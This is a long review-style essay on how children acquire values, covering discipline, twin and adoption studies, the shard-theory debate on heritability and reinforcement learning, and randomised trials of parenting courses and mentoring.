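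Another possibility is that people are born ready to learn whatever norms they find. Joan Silk, who worked on both of House's studies, told ASU Now in *Choose the generous reward* (2019), "We are prepared to learn how to be good." The results with the films and the slideshow support this, since the children adjusted within minutes and without any reward from the researchers. But this readiness may itself be learned, as over-imitation may be. The delay also needs explaining, because three-year-olds already protest when a puppet breaks a rule. House and colleagues think children become willing only later to follow norms that require giving something up.

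Differences in local rewards could also produce the pattern. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite reports that Aka carers may withhold food from children who refuse to share, or hit or insult them, and that San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-old babies to give things away. If adults reward sharing this early, children might be expected to differ between societies long before the age of eight. However, the same rewards can affect children differently at different ages if older children give more weight to what happens later.

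Suppose a child who gives away a sweet loses a reward of 1 now, and six steps later receives thanks worth 2 in one village and 1 in another. The Q-learning formula multiplies the later reward by γ⁶ to get its present value.

| | Thanks worth 2 | Thanks worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger child, γ = 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Older child, γ = 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

The younger children keep the sweet in both villages because they value the thanks less than the sweet, which is worth 1 to them. Among the older children, only those in the first village share. If children lost nothing by giving, both age groups would share in both villages. House and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2013. Societies diverged only when sharing meant giving something up, so the late divergence does not rule out external reward as an explanation. Nobody could thank the children in the anonymous game, but a child might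 still share there out of a habit formed in situations where sharing did earn thanks.

The theory that internal reward shapes children's values is harder to test by comparing societies if the reward function isn't specified. Shard theory can explain both the similarities and the differences between children in different societies, because children everywhere could have similar reward circuits but come to value different things depending on which acts make the people around them smile.

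Studying children who move to a new society could help separate the explanations. If children are born ready to learn norms, they should start to follow the new ones soon after noticing them. If they depend on external reward, they should change gradually, as adults repeatedly thank and scold them. Researchers could also look for communities where adults agree that sharing is right but rarely thank or scold children over it, and see whether the children share anyway.

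Researchers could test for inborn preferences by teaching some children a new norm in favour of sharing and others a new norm against it, with equal explanation and reward, and comparing how readily each group learns. House's films came close to this test. The film in favour of sharing had the more consistent effect, but in some of the societies so few children shared after the neutral film that the film against sharing could hardly reduce sharing further. A fair comparison would need places where about half of the children share to begin with.

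## Parenting, twins and adopted children

Parents in the same society can discipline their children very differently. One mother explains to her son that he has hurt his friend, another smacks hers, and a third hardly reacts. If parents shape children's values by reward and punishment, these children should grow up with different values. The behaviourists interviewed mothers and found few such differences, but later psychologists found more by focusing on particular kinds of discipline.

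### Explaining, smacking and fear

Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist, distinguished three kinds of discipline. Some parents assert their power by threatening, smacking or taking things away. Some withdraw their love for a while, for instance by ignoring the child. Others use induction, explaining how the child's act has affected someone else. In a 1967 study of seventh-graders by Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein, middle-class children whose mothers often used induction tended to feel guiltier about wrongdoing and to be more considerate. Those whose mothers often asserted their power tended to have a weaker conscience. The researchers found few such links for fathers or in lower-class families.

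Hoffman thought induction works through empathy. A boy who has pushed a girl over sees her cry and feels some of her distress. His father then tells him that she is crying because he pushed her, which turns the distress into guilt. The father has to be firm enough to get the boy's attention, but if he is too frightening, the boy will worry about himself rather than the girl. After many such episodes, the boy remembers the lesson but not who taught it, and comes to think of it as his own.

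This is close to an account of internal reward. The boy's own brain supplies the penalty, and his father only tells him which of his acts caused it. It would also explain why giving children a reason worked so well in Parke's experiments with forbidden toys, although telling a child that a toy might break doesn't give him anyone to empathise with.

Physical punishment has a worse record. Gershoff's *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences* combined studies of how it relates to 11 aspects of children's behaviour and experience. Children whose parents hit them more tended to be more aggressive and to internalize moral standards less, though they also tended to obey more at the time. In UT Austin's *To spank or not to spank*, Gershoff calls immediate compliance the only positive outcome and says spanking did not make children more compliant when their parents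 weren't there. This fits Toner's comparison with rats that behave only while the shocks continue. However, *The State of Research on the Effects of Physical Punishment* points out that the finding on immediate compliance comes from only five studies, and that in two of them physical punishment was associated with less compliance.

Researchers disagree about how harmful smacking is. *Physical punishment of children by US parents* describes two reviews that are less critical of smacking than Gershoff's. Larzelere and Kuhn concluded in 2005 that an open-handed swat may work with children aged two to six when milder discipline has failed, and Ferguson considered the long-term harm "trivial to small".

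The effect of discipline may also depend on the child. Grazyna Kochanska followed about 100 American children from the age of two or three and tested their conscience, for example by seeing whether they would break a rule when left alone. Among fearful children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience. Among fearless children, gentle discipline made little difference, but those securely attached to their mothers had a stronger conscience. Kochanska suggested that a quiet reproach is enough to make a timid child uneasy, while a bold child needs a positive reason to cooperate, such as a good relationship with the person asking. If so, the same words from a mother can produce a strong internal penalty in one of her children and almost none in another.

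### Why the correlations can mislead

All these studies compare families that already differ, so they cannot easily show that discipline causes the differences between children. A short-tempered father may smack his son and also pass on genes that make the son short-tempered. Smacking would then be correlated with aggression even if it had no effect on children.

Children also provoke some of the treatment they get. A boy who kicks his sister every day will get more smacks than a placid boy, whatever his parents think about discipline. In a 1998 study of adopted children, Thomas O'Connor and colleagues found that those whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour received harsher treatment from their adoptive parents than other adopted children did. The adoptive parents were not genetically related to the children, so the most likely explanation is that the children's behaviour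 provoked the harsher treatment.

Researchers can partly correct for this by taking account of how aggressive each child was to begin with. *Corporal punishment and violent behavior spectrum*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.24 between physical punishment and violent behaviour. *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?* covers 14 studies that followed children over time and controlled for their earlier behaviour. Seven of these separated ordinary spanking from more severe punishment, and the harmful effects they found were small (0.05 to 0.07), mixed or indistinguishable from zero. The two sets of studies measured somewhat different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the simple correlation does not come from spanking making children worse. In one of the seven, children's own reports suggested that spanking reduced aggression among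 those aged four to seven and increased it among those aged eight to eleven.

In *Heritability*, Byrnes dismisses as garbage all studies that link childhood events to adult outcomes without controlling for genes. This is fair when a study infers a cause from correlation alone, but less fair to Kochanska's, which linked gentle discipline to conscience only in fearful children. It is not obvious why shared genes would produce that pattern.

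### How twin studies work

Researchers study twins to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers using the standard method attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

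The method divides the differences between people in a population into three shares that add up to 1. A is heritability. C is the shared environment, meaning influences that make children raised in the same home alike. E is the nonshared environment, which covers everything that makes children of one home differ for reasons other than genes, including chance and measurement error. Identical twins share all of A and C, and fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so the correlations within pairs should be

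identical twins: r = A + C

fraternal twins: r = ½A + C

Suppose researchers measure generosity and find a correlation of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The difference, 0.20, is half the heritability, so heritability is 0.40. The shared environment then accounts for 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 of the variation, and the nonshared environment for 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. *Book Review*, an essay on a recent book by the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, calls the equations behind this calculation the Falconer equations.

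The results depend on several assumptions, including that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical. If such treatment raised the correlation between identical twins by 0.05, the true heritability in the example would be 0.30, not 0.40. Researchers have tested this assumption with twins whose parents were wrong about whether the twins were identical or fraternal, and the results generally support it. Parents can treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike without violating the assumption, since the method counts that as an effect of genes.

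Another assumption is that parents are no more alike genetically than two people chosen at random. This is doubtful for values, because religious people tend to marry each other. If fraternal twins shared 60% of the relevant genes rather than half, the same two correlations would give a heritability of 0.50 and a shared-environment effect of zero.

The method also assumes that each gene has a separate effect. If particular combinations of genes matter, identical twins will share all of them and fraternal twins only a few, and the simple equations can give wrong answers. In a German study of children's values by Kandler and colleagues, the correlations for benevolence (concern for the welfare of people close to oneself) were 0.45 for identical twins and 0.12 for fraternal twins of the same sex. The equations then give an estimate of −0.21 for the effect of the shared environment, which is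 impossible. Researchers need a more complicated model in such cases.

Kochanska's findings raise another problem for the simple method. If fearfulness is partly genetic, identical twins will tend to respond to their mother's discipline in the same way, while fraternal twins may not. The method counts this as heritability, even though the mother's discipline was one of the causes. Studies of how long people stay in education have looked for such interactions between genes and environment and not found them, but they may still exist for conscience.

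*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* argues that culture can look just like genetics unless researchers have special data to separate the two. Studies that examine DNA directly also find much less heritability than twin studies do. In a passage that appears in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, Turkheimer writes that the estimates for human behaviour, once corrected for differences between families, are closer to 0.1 than to 0.5. Byrnes thinks the gap for personality exists mostly because combinations of genes matter, while DNA studies usually add up the effects of single genes. Turkheimer accepts that identical twins are unusually alike and mainly disputes what this means. The exact percentages in twin studies therefore deserve little trust, but the whole pattern would be hard to explain without genes.

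Even a perfectly accurate heritability estimate would not show how a trait develops. Turkheimer repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises red hair. If parents neglected red-haired children and schools turned them away, these children would do badly on intelligence tests, and genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence. Kindness could be heritable in a similarly indirect way if adults smiled more at pretty babies and the babies learned from the smiles to like people. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer also warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity. Heritability would rise if every family brought up its children in the same way, because upbringing would then explain less of the difference between children.

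### Twins' values

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range leaves out estimates too small to be significant, so it makes values look more consistently heritable than they are. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the nonshared environment contributed to every value.

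Most of this research is on adults, but Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*. The children read short descriptions of people, such as someone who is always polite and tries never to disturb others, and rated how similar they were to each person. "Value" here means a priority that people report, not necessarily one that guides what they do.

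Data from the parents made it possible to test how children come to resemble them. If mothers and fathers do not choose each other for their values, the correlation between parent and child should be

r = ½A + the parent's own influence

Kandler and colleagues estimated a heritability of 27% for conformity, which includes politeness. Genes alone would therefore produce a parent-child correlation of about 0.14. The actual correlations were between 0.06 and 0.12, which leaves no resemblance for parents' influence to explain. This is surprising, since parents work hard to teach politeness.

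The full model also allowed for parents who choose partners like themselves. It gave the following shares of the differences between children.

| Value | Genes | Parents' influence | Other environment that twins share | Nonshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40% | 1% | 0% | 57% |
| Conformity | 27% | 0% | 11% | 62% |
| Security | 0% | 4% | 11% | 85% |
| Power | 21% | 3% | 13% | 58% |
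| Average of all eight values | 26% | 1% | 7% | 65% |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because parents who pass on genes for a value may also provide a home that encourages it, and the model counts this overlap separately. Part of the nonshared environment's share is measurement error, which is expected when nine-year-olds fill in questionnaires. After correction for this error, the average share for genes was 37%, but parents' influence was still only 1%.

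The 1% figure depends on the assumption that the same genes affect a value equally at nine and at forty. If partly different genes matter at the two ages, genes explain less of the resemblance between parents and children, and the parents' influence must explain more. The study also measured only differences between children. Children, mothers and fathers all rated benevolence far above power. Nearly all parents may teach their children that kindness is more important than being in charge, but no twin study could detect the effect of such shared teaching.

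Studies of kind behaviour have found a larger role for genes. In Israel, mothers rated how much their seven-year-old twins shared, helped and comforted others, among other things. *The prosocial personality and its facets* (2015) reports that these ratings reflected a common tendency with a heritability of 69%. The shared environment contributed only to kindness, defined as a positive attitude to other people and pleasure in their happiness, and accounted for 35% of the differences in it. The genetic analysis included only 165 pairs, and each mother rated both of her twins. A mother who thinks of her fraternal twins as "the kind one" and "the wild one" may exaggerate the contrast, which would make kindness look more heritable than it is.

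The shared environment may matter more at younger ages. In a large study of British twins, also published in 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin found that it accounted for 47% of the differences in parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour at age two, but only 3% at age seven, while heritability rose from 32% to 61%. Dahl's experiment, in which encouragement and praise affected only the infants under 15 months, is consistent with this. External reward at home may have more influence on how early a child starts to help than on how helpful the child eventually becomes.

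### Harsh parents and warm parents

Twin studies can also separate the genetic and environmental parts of a link between two things, such as parenting and kindness. Researchers compare how harshly a parent treats one twin with how kind the other twin is. If this link is stronger in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, genes are part of the reason that harshness and unkindness go together. If it is equally strong in both, the reason is something the twins share other than their genes.

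Knafo and Plomin studied 9,319 pairs of twins in *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006). When the twins were three, four and seven, their parents described their feelings towards each twin and how they disciplined them. Children whose parents were harsh and punitive tended to be less prosocial, and genetic factors largely explained this link. Children whose parents were warm and disciplined them without coercion tended to be more prosocial, which was mainly explained by the twins' shared environment.

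The first result suggests that parents' harshness is more a response to children's unhelpfulness than a cause of it. The second is more encouraging for parents, but it does not prove that warmth makes children kind. Warm parents may also pass on genes for kindness, and because they do so to both kinds of twins, this would appear as shared environment in the analysis. Parents who tend to see the good in people may also rate both their own feelings and their children more favourably.

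Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025), in *Parenting in childhood predicts personality in early adulthood*, avoided most of these problems by comparing British identical twins whose mothers treated them differently. The twins in each pair had the same genes and the same home, so neither could explain a difference between them. When the twins were five and ten, interviewers asked each mother to talk about each child for five minutes. Trained raters then scored the recordings for warmth and dissatisfaction. One mother called her daughter "my ray of sunshine", while another said she hated hers. When the twins were 18, a different interviewer visited each twin and rated their personality.

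Among about 570 pairs of identical twins, the twin who had received more affection tended to be slightly more agreeable (0.13), more conscientious (0.13) and more open to experience (0.10). These figures show the difference, in standard deviations, for each additional standard deviation of affection. A difference of 0.13 would move an average 18-year-old up about five places in a group of 100. For agreeableness, which included being considerate and not being spiteful, the link was 0.18 in the whole sample, so most of it remained after the researchers removed the influence of genes and the shared home. There was no reliable difference in extraversion or neuroticism.

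Wertz and colleagues also checked whether the less loved twins had been more difficult to begin with. Controlling for behavioural and emotional problems at age five hardly changed the results. When they left out families with signs of physical or sexual abuse, the figure for agreeableness fell to 0.07 and could have been due to chance. So the evidence that ordinary differences in affection make people more considerate is weak, while the evidence on conscientiousness is somewhat stronger. Twins may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

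The study concerns personality, which overlaps with values but is not the same. It also doesn't show how the affection had its effect. A loving mother may praise more often, her praise may feel better, or her child may be keener to copy her, and any of these could make the child more considerate. The comparison also can't detect the effects of what a mother does for both twins alike.

### Adopted children, politics and religion

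Adoption studies can measure the shared environment more directly. Unrelated children raised in the same family are no more genetically alike than strangers, so any extra similarity between them should come from the home or its surroundings. If an adult adoptee shares the adoptive parents' views, genes cannot be the reason either.

However, agencies do not place children at random and may match a child to a similar family. They also reject unsuitable parents, so adoptive homes vary less than homes in general. If hardly any adoptive parents neglect their children, an adoption study cannot show how neglect affects children.

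In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues published a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were, on average, over 30. For most of the seven political and religious attitudes they measured, parents passed on some of their views through genes and some in other ways. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the parental environment mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. Egalitarianism is an attitude to fairness, so this is good evidence that the home can have a lasting influence on a moral value.

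Other studies suggest that upbringing influences which group people join more than how strongly they believe. In *Heritability*, Byrnes cites Hatemi and McDermott (2012), who found that the shared environment strongly affects which political party people identify with but not whether they are liberal or conservative. Eaves and colleagues (1990) also found a strong effect on religious affiliation. Someone who grows up Catholic usually remains Catholic, at least in name, but may or may not be devout. Willoughby's result for political orientation does not fit this pattern neatly, so it is still uncertain where upbringing matters more and where it matters less.

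In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. For childhood, the shared environment accounted for 56% of the differences and genes for 12%. For adulthood, the figures were 18% and 44%. The men may have misremembered their childhood, but the change is easy to understand, because adults can stop going to the church their parents took them to.

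### Harris and the critics

Judith Rich Harris drew the most radical conclusion from such research. In a 1995 article and in *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), she argued that parents have no important lasting effect on their children's personalities, apart from the genes they pass on. Adoptive siblings are hardly more alike in personality than strangers, so she reasoned that whatever parents do to all their children cannot matter much. In her view, children learn how to behave separately for each setting and do not apply what they learn at home elsewhere. The children of immigrants, for example, may speak their parents' language at home, but they speak their peers' language without their parents' accent. Harris thought that children get their lasting habits from their peer group. Religion was among the exceptions, since children mostly practise it at home.

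Shard theory also implies that learning is tied to the situations where it happened, and so do the low correlations between different tests of honesty in Hartshorne and May's study. But a girl who learns at home to be honest with her parents has still acquired a value that affects how she treats some people, though questionnaires about her general personality may miss it.

In 2000 Andrew Collins, Eleanor Maccoby and three other psychologists replied to Harris and to behaviour geneticists. They accepted that earlier researchers had overstated what correlations between parents and children could show, but objected that dividing differences into shares for genes and environment ignores how the two work together. For example, the same discipline affects fearful and fearless children differently. They added that parents influence which friends their children have, and that experiments in which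 parents learned new methods had changed children's behaviour. Randomised trials of this kind can test whether parents matter without having to separate out the effects of genes.

Byrnes largely agrees with Harris but lists exceptions. Twin and adoption studies can only reveal the effects of things that some ordinary families do and others don't. They reveal little about severe neglect or about methods that hardly any parent uses. A father with a therapist's skill might be able to teach his daughter to cope with despair for the rest of her life, but twin studies wouldn't detect it. An effect can also be worth having even if it is small compared with all the differences in a population. For example, someone can think parents should be kind without believing that kindness transforms a child's personality.

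The results mean that differences in what ordinary parents praise and punish probably explain only a small part of the differences in their children's values. This agrees with the disappointing findings from the interviews of the 1950s. The results don't show whether children would have these values if no one ever praised or punished them.

### Is shard theory a blank-slate theory?

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such findings to criticise shard theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" view, meaning one that leaves genes little part in forming the mind. Miller argued that a theory can include a few inborn rewards, such as a taste for sugar, and still be open to this criticism, because even the most radical behaviourists accepted those.

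Miller listed dozens of heritable traits, including moral intuitions, sensitivity to injustice, attitudes to dishonesty and political views. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49 and usually little effect of the shared environment. The heritability of many traits rises with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argued that shard theory implies instead that genes matter most at birth, when they set up the reward circuits, and less as experience accumulates. Twin studies of brain scans also show that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, which Pope and Turner describe as largely random at the start.

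Miller also rejected the argument that genes have no access to learned concepts. Miller pointed out that genes have no access to a finished heart or spine either, yet evolution has produced both. Variants that happen to build a better heart spread.

Pope replied that shard theory makes no strong prediction about heritability, except that it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. The theory is mainly a claim about how genes can influence values. Pope expected reward circuits to vary between people, and drew a comparison with foxes. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selecting the tamest in each generation, which would have been impossible if the foxes had not differed genetically. Pope thought the differences were in their reward circuits.

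Pope also rejected the idea that heritability should fall with age, because reward circuits operate throughout life and their influence can accumulate. In response to the brain scans, Pope argued that genes can determine which brain regions connect, and how densely, without determining what a region will learn. Pope added that the human genome has only about three billion letters, too few to specify the contents of a brain. A critic answered that a short program can produce a very long output, so the genome's size limits how complicated its instructions are but not how much of the brain they can shape.

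Pope's argument about heritability is more convincing, since inherited differences in reward circuits would make learned values heritable too. Miller's comparison with the heart is a fair reminder that evolution can find solutions nobody has thought of. But learned concepts, unlike hearts, may not develop in the same place in everyone. Evidence about brains, rather than heritability, is needed to determine whether evolution has found a way for genes to act directly on those concepts.

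Miller also complained that shard theory offers few predictions about which values people will have, and Pope's reply does not address this. Evolutionary psychologists ask what problem a behaviour evolved to solve and use the answer to predict its details. For example, they might expect people to be angrier at cheats than at clumsy partners. Shard theory makes few such predictions because it starts from what genes can build and makes little use of this reasoning.

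### How reinforcement could leave parents with little influence

Byrnes believes that adult personality is heritable and hardly depends on parents, and also that people acquire their goals by reinforcement learning. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that these beliefs are compatible, and that many people see a conflict because they make two mistaken assumptions about reinforcement.

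Parents control only a small share of a child's rewards. They can praise a boy a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and he may not enjoy the praise. If he finds defiant thoughts exciting, his brain can reward him for them thousands of times a day, as soon as he has them. Around his parents, he learns how to satisfy his own reward function, which may mean learning not to get caught.

The second mistaken assumption is that people stop learning when they grow up. As they change jobs, friends and cities, they try other ways of living and keep the ones they find rewarding. The effects of upbringing fade, while inherited differences in what people find rewarding remain. Byrnes cites rapid changes in adult opinion, such as the growing acceptance of gay marriage in the United States, as evidence that people do not simply keep what they learned as children.

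The Q-learning formula shows how this could work. Suppose that half of all boys get an internal reward of 0.8 from helping and the other half get 0.2, entirely because of their genes. Half of the families, regardless of the boys' genes, thank their sons for helping, which adds 0.5. While the boys live at home, those with the higher internal reward come to value helping at 1.3 if their parents thank them and 0.8 if not. The others come to value it at 0.7 and 0.2. After the boys leave home, nobody thanks them. If α is 0.2, the extra value from being thanked shrinks by a fifth each time they help, so after ten acts the original 0.5 has shrunk to about 0.05.

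| | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Living at home | 59% | 41% |
| After ten acts of help without thanks | 99% | 1% |

In this example, heritability rises with age and the effect of the shared environment almost disappears, as in Koenig's results on religion, although every boy learned the value of helping from reward alone. In real data, chance and measurement error would lower both figures. The example shows that Pope conceded too much, because even a heritability close to 100% would be compatible with learning by reinforcement.

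### Can this reply be tested?

If shard theory is consistent with any level of heritability, twin studies of this sort cannot support or undermine it. The reply to Miller therefore removes an objection to the theory but provides no evidence for it.

Byrnes's version predicts that upbringing will have lasting effects on choices that adults seldom test, such as which religion to belong to, and little lasting effect on things they try repeatedly, such as being kind to a colleague. In the example, the effect of thanks faded because the boys went on helping and found out what helping was worth to them. A person who never tries an alternative, like the boy who leaves the biscuit tin alone, has no chance to correct what he learned as a child.

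The findings on religious and party affiliation fit this prediction, but Byrnes knew about them when developing the explanation. In a better test, independent judges would rate how often adults have occasion to try living without each value on a list. Researchers could then measure how much the shared environment affects each value in adult twins and adoptees. If the effect was just as large for values that people test every week as for those they never test, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's explanation. Willoughby's result on egalitarianism may already be hard to reconcile with it, since adults have many chances to find out whether they like treating people as equals.

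Researchers could also test whether inherited differences in reward cause inherited differences in values by measuring how strongly twin babies respond to smiles and to crying, then seeing how kind the children are years later. If Pope and Byrnes are right, identical twins should respond more alike than fraternal twins, and these early responses should explain much of the heritability of later kindness. If they explained none of it, genes would have to work in some other way. A reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* suggests, for example, that someone who is small and weak because of their genes has more to fear from aggressive people, and so may become more anxious even with the same reward function as everyone else.

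However, a failed prediction might only show that the researchers had measured the wrong reward. Byrnes admits that nobody knows what kind of reward function would make defiant thoughts enjoyable, and has also proposed an inborn reward for other people's approval, which a test with smiles might miss. People blind from birth have never seen a smile but still care about others, which is evidence against a smile detector being the only source of kindness. A defender of shard theory can plausibly answer that their brains respond to laughter or a friendly voice. Someone could test this with children who are both deaf and blind, but if those children also cared about others, the defender could suggest that their brains respond to touch.

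## Trials that change how children are raised

Twin and adoption studies reveal little about parenting methods that few parents use, but a randomised trial can test such a method directly. Researchers randomly assign families to two groups. They teach one group of parents a new method or give their children a new experience, and leave the other group alone or on a waiting list. Apart from chance differences, the two groups start out with the same genes, temperaments and habits, so a later difference between the children should come from the programme. Random assignment also ensures that the children's earlier behaviour didn't determine who received the programme.

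Most of the trials have tested courses for parents of disobedient or aggressive children. Many of these courses draw on reinforcement theory, including Patterson's account of how a parent and child can learn from ordinary quarrels to treat each other worse.

### Coercion theory

Patterson's coercion theory relies on negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because something unpleasant stopped after it.

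1. A mother tells her son to turn off the television, and he whines.
2. She repeats the order more loudly, and he shouts.
3. She gives in. Her nagging stops and he keeps his programme, both of which reinforce his shouting.
4. His shouting stops too, which reinforces her giving in.
5. Next time he shouts sooner. On days when she wins by shouting louder, the sudden quiet reinforces her shouting instead, and over the months the quarrels get fiercer.

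*Reciprocity and coercion*, an early statement of the theory, describes one-sided exchanges in families with a difficult child, in which one person used coercion and tended to get a reward for it, while the other complied and got relief. Neither has to intend this. A mother may sincerely believe she never rewards shouting, which is one reason interviews with mothers could miss the process.

Patterson's group had found that parents of aggressive boys did not reinforce aggression more often than other parents did. Coercion theory can accommodate this if what matters is how well shouting works compared with the alternatives. The matching law, a principle from behaviour analysis, says that

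share of conflicts in which the boy shouts = S / (S + T)

where S is how often shouting ends a conflict and T is how often talking does. If shouting works 60% of the time and talking 20%, he should shout in 75% of conflicts. If both work 60% of the time, he should shout in only half, although his mother gives in to shouting just as often.

In *Individual differences in social aggression*, researchers tested this by observing ten aggressive and ten non-aggressive boys with their mothers for ten hours each. Each boy tended to choose the tactics that had most often got his mother to end a conflict in earlier sessions. The mothers likewise tended to choose the tactics that had most often got their sons to end one. The order of events supports the theory, but the sample was small and the researchers didn't change how the mothers responded.

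According to the Behaviorist Book Club, which summarises research on behaviour, a 1986 study found that it mattered whether the child could predict the mother's reaction, but how often she gave in did not matter by itself. This is only a brief summary of one study, but it suggests that relief from uncertainty may also be rewarding.

The larger pattern of escalation has better support. Speyer, Hang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of harsh parenting practices in early‐ to middle‐childhood socioemotional development*, followed 14,037 British children at ages three, five and seven. They found that harsh parenting and children's behaviour problems influenced each other within the same family over time, so the link can't be explained by some families always being worse on both counts. But a bad year, such as one when a father loses his job, could still make both worse.

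### Teaching parents to respond differently

If coercion theory is right, parents should be able to reverse the process. Courses teach them to praise good behaviour, ignore whining, and respond to serious misbehaviour with a mild consequence, such as putting away a toy when a child plays too roughly with it.

In *What to Teach Parents to Reduce Disruptive Child Behavior*, Leijten, Gardner and colleagues combined 154 randomised trials of parenting courses in which the children's average age was between two and nine. On average, the courses reduced disruptive behaviour, as rated by parents, by 0.47 standard deviations. This means the average child whose parents had taken a course was rated as better behaved than about 68% of the children in the comparison groups.

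The benefit was larger where there was more trouble to begin with. It was 0.69 for children whose families had sought treatment, 0.55 for children identified as disruptive by screening, and 0.27 for families at higher risk, such as those in poverty. In trials open to all families it was 0.21, which could have been due to chance. Haglund, Lovén and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of universal parental support programs*, found a similar figure of 0.18 for courses open to everyone. That effect was significant when the courses were compared with a waiting list but not with an alternative programme, and the long-term effects were small and could have been due to chance.

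Leijten and colleagues also compared courses by the techniques they taught. Of 26 techniques, only positive reinforcement in general, praise in particular, and natural or logical consequences were associated with larger effects overall. Courses that taught positive reinforcement had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.22 for courses that did not. *A meta-analytic review of components associated with parent training program effectiveness* (2008), an earlier analysis of 77 evaluations, linked larger effects to a partly different list that included time-out, consistency, emotional communication and practising with one's own child during the course.

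These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials themselves, because researchers did not randomly assign what each course taught. Nearly all of the courses taught positive reinforcement, so the few that did not may have been unusual in other ways. Still, the results are what we would expect from a reinforcement theory, and they show that praise can be useful even though promised prizes sometimes backfire in the laboratory.

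In a second analysis of 42 trials, Leijten and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 straight after the course and 0.31 a year later. No technique made the effects last longer. Another meta-analysis, cited in *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, found that 16% of effects faded after the course and 12% emerged only later. *Introduction to the Special Issue* mentions benefits 10 to 14 years after a course called Helping the Noncompliant Child.

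The most informative recent follow-up found less impressive results. Ramchandani, Elkes and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐term follow‐up of a randomised controlled trial of a brief home‐based parenting*, followed English families who had joined a trial when their children were one or two and already showed more behaviour problems than most. Half of the 300 families had received six home visits, in which a therapist filmed parent and child together and discussed the recording with the parent. The effect was 0.20 after the visits, 0.17 at two years and 0.11 at six years, when the researchers had data on 244 children. They estimated an 86% probability that the programme still had some benefit at six years, but the 95% interval for the effect ran from a benefit of 0.32 to a harm of 0.09.

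Reinforcement could explain both lasting and fading effects. *Longer-Term Outcomes of the Incredible Years Parenting Intervention* points out that a calmer child rewards the parents for keeping up their new habits, but a few lapses on tiring evenings may restart the old cycle. Sharp, Roff and colleagues (2026) write in *Pilot RCT of a new treatment for child conduct problems* that parent training also fails altogether with a substantial number of children.

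### Conduct or values

Most of these trials measured tantrums, defiance and aggression, which can decrease without a child caring more about other people. A boy may stop shouting only because it no longer gets his mother to keep the television on. A purely selfish learner following the Q-learning formula would improve in the same way.

One check is how the children behave where nobody has changed the rewards. *Parent- and teacher-reported long-term effects of parent training on child conduct problems* describes a trial with families who were receiving child protection or other support services. After a parenting course, parents reported better behaviour at home, but staff at daycare and school saw no such improvement. Either the children had learned how to behave with their parents, or the parents had come to see them more kindly. Another programme, the Family Check-Up, reduced defiance both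 at home and at school up to the age of seven and a half, according to *Genetic and contextual risks and developmental mechanisms underlying childhood aggression*. In that programme at least, something seems to have carried over from home to school, but it may have been self-control rather than values, since studies have also found that the Family Check-Up improves children's ability to hold back an impulse.

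Ramchandani and colleagues came closer to measuring values. At the six-year follow-up, parents answered seven questions about callous and unemotional traits, four of them from a scale of kindness and helpfulness. Children in the programme scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, with a 97% probability of some benefit. But the parents knew whether they had received the visits. Teachers rated general difficulties for only 101 of the children. They gave slightly worse scores to those in the programme, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

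### A mentor for a year

In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Germany in which they tried to change children's kindness. They studied children aged about seven to nine in Bonn and Cologne whose parents had low incomes, had less education or were single. They randomly chose 212 of 590 such families and offered each child a mentor, usually a student, through an existing charity programme. The mentor and child typically spent one afternoon a week together, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. About a quarter of the children offered a mentor never got one, mostly for practical reasons. The rest met theirs 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in total.

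The researchers measured prosociality in three ways. Children divided tokens between themselves and children they would never meet. They could exchange the tokens they kept for toys or, in a follow-up two years later, for money. The children also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful the children were. The interviewers did not know which children had been offered a mentor.

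After the programme, children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the combined measure than those who had not. This closed the gap with a group of children from better-off families. Two years later, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations. The improvement was clearer in sharing and trust than in the mothers' ratings, where the difference could have been due to chance.

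This is better evidence of a change in values than a drop in tantrums, because the children had to give something up to share with strangers, and the difference on the combined measure lasted long after the mentor had gone. But trust is a belief about other people rather than a concern for them. An interviewer was also with each child during the sharing games, so some of the children may have become keener to impress a friendly adult.

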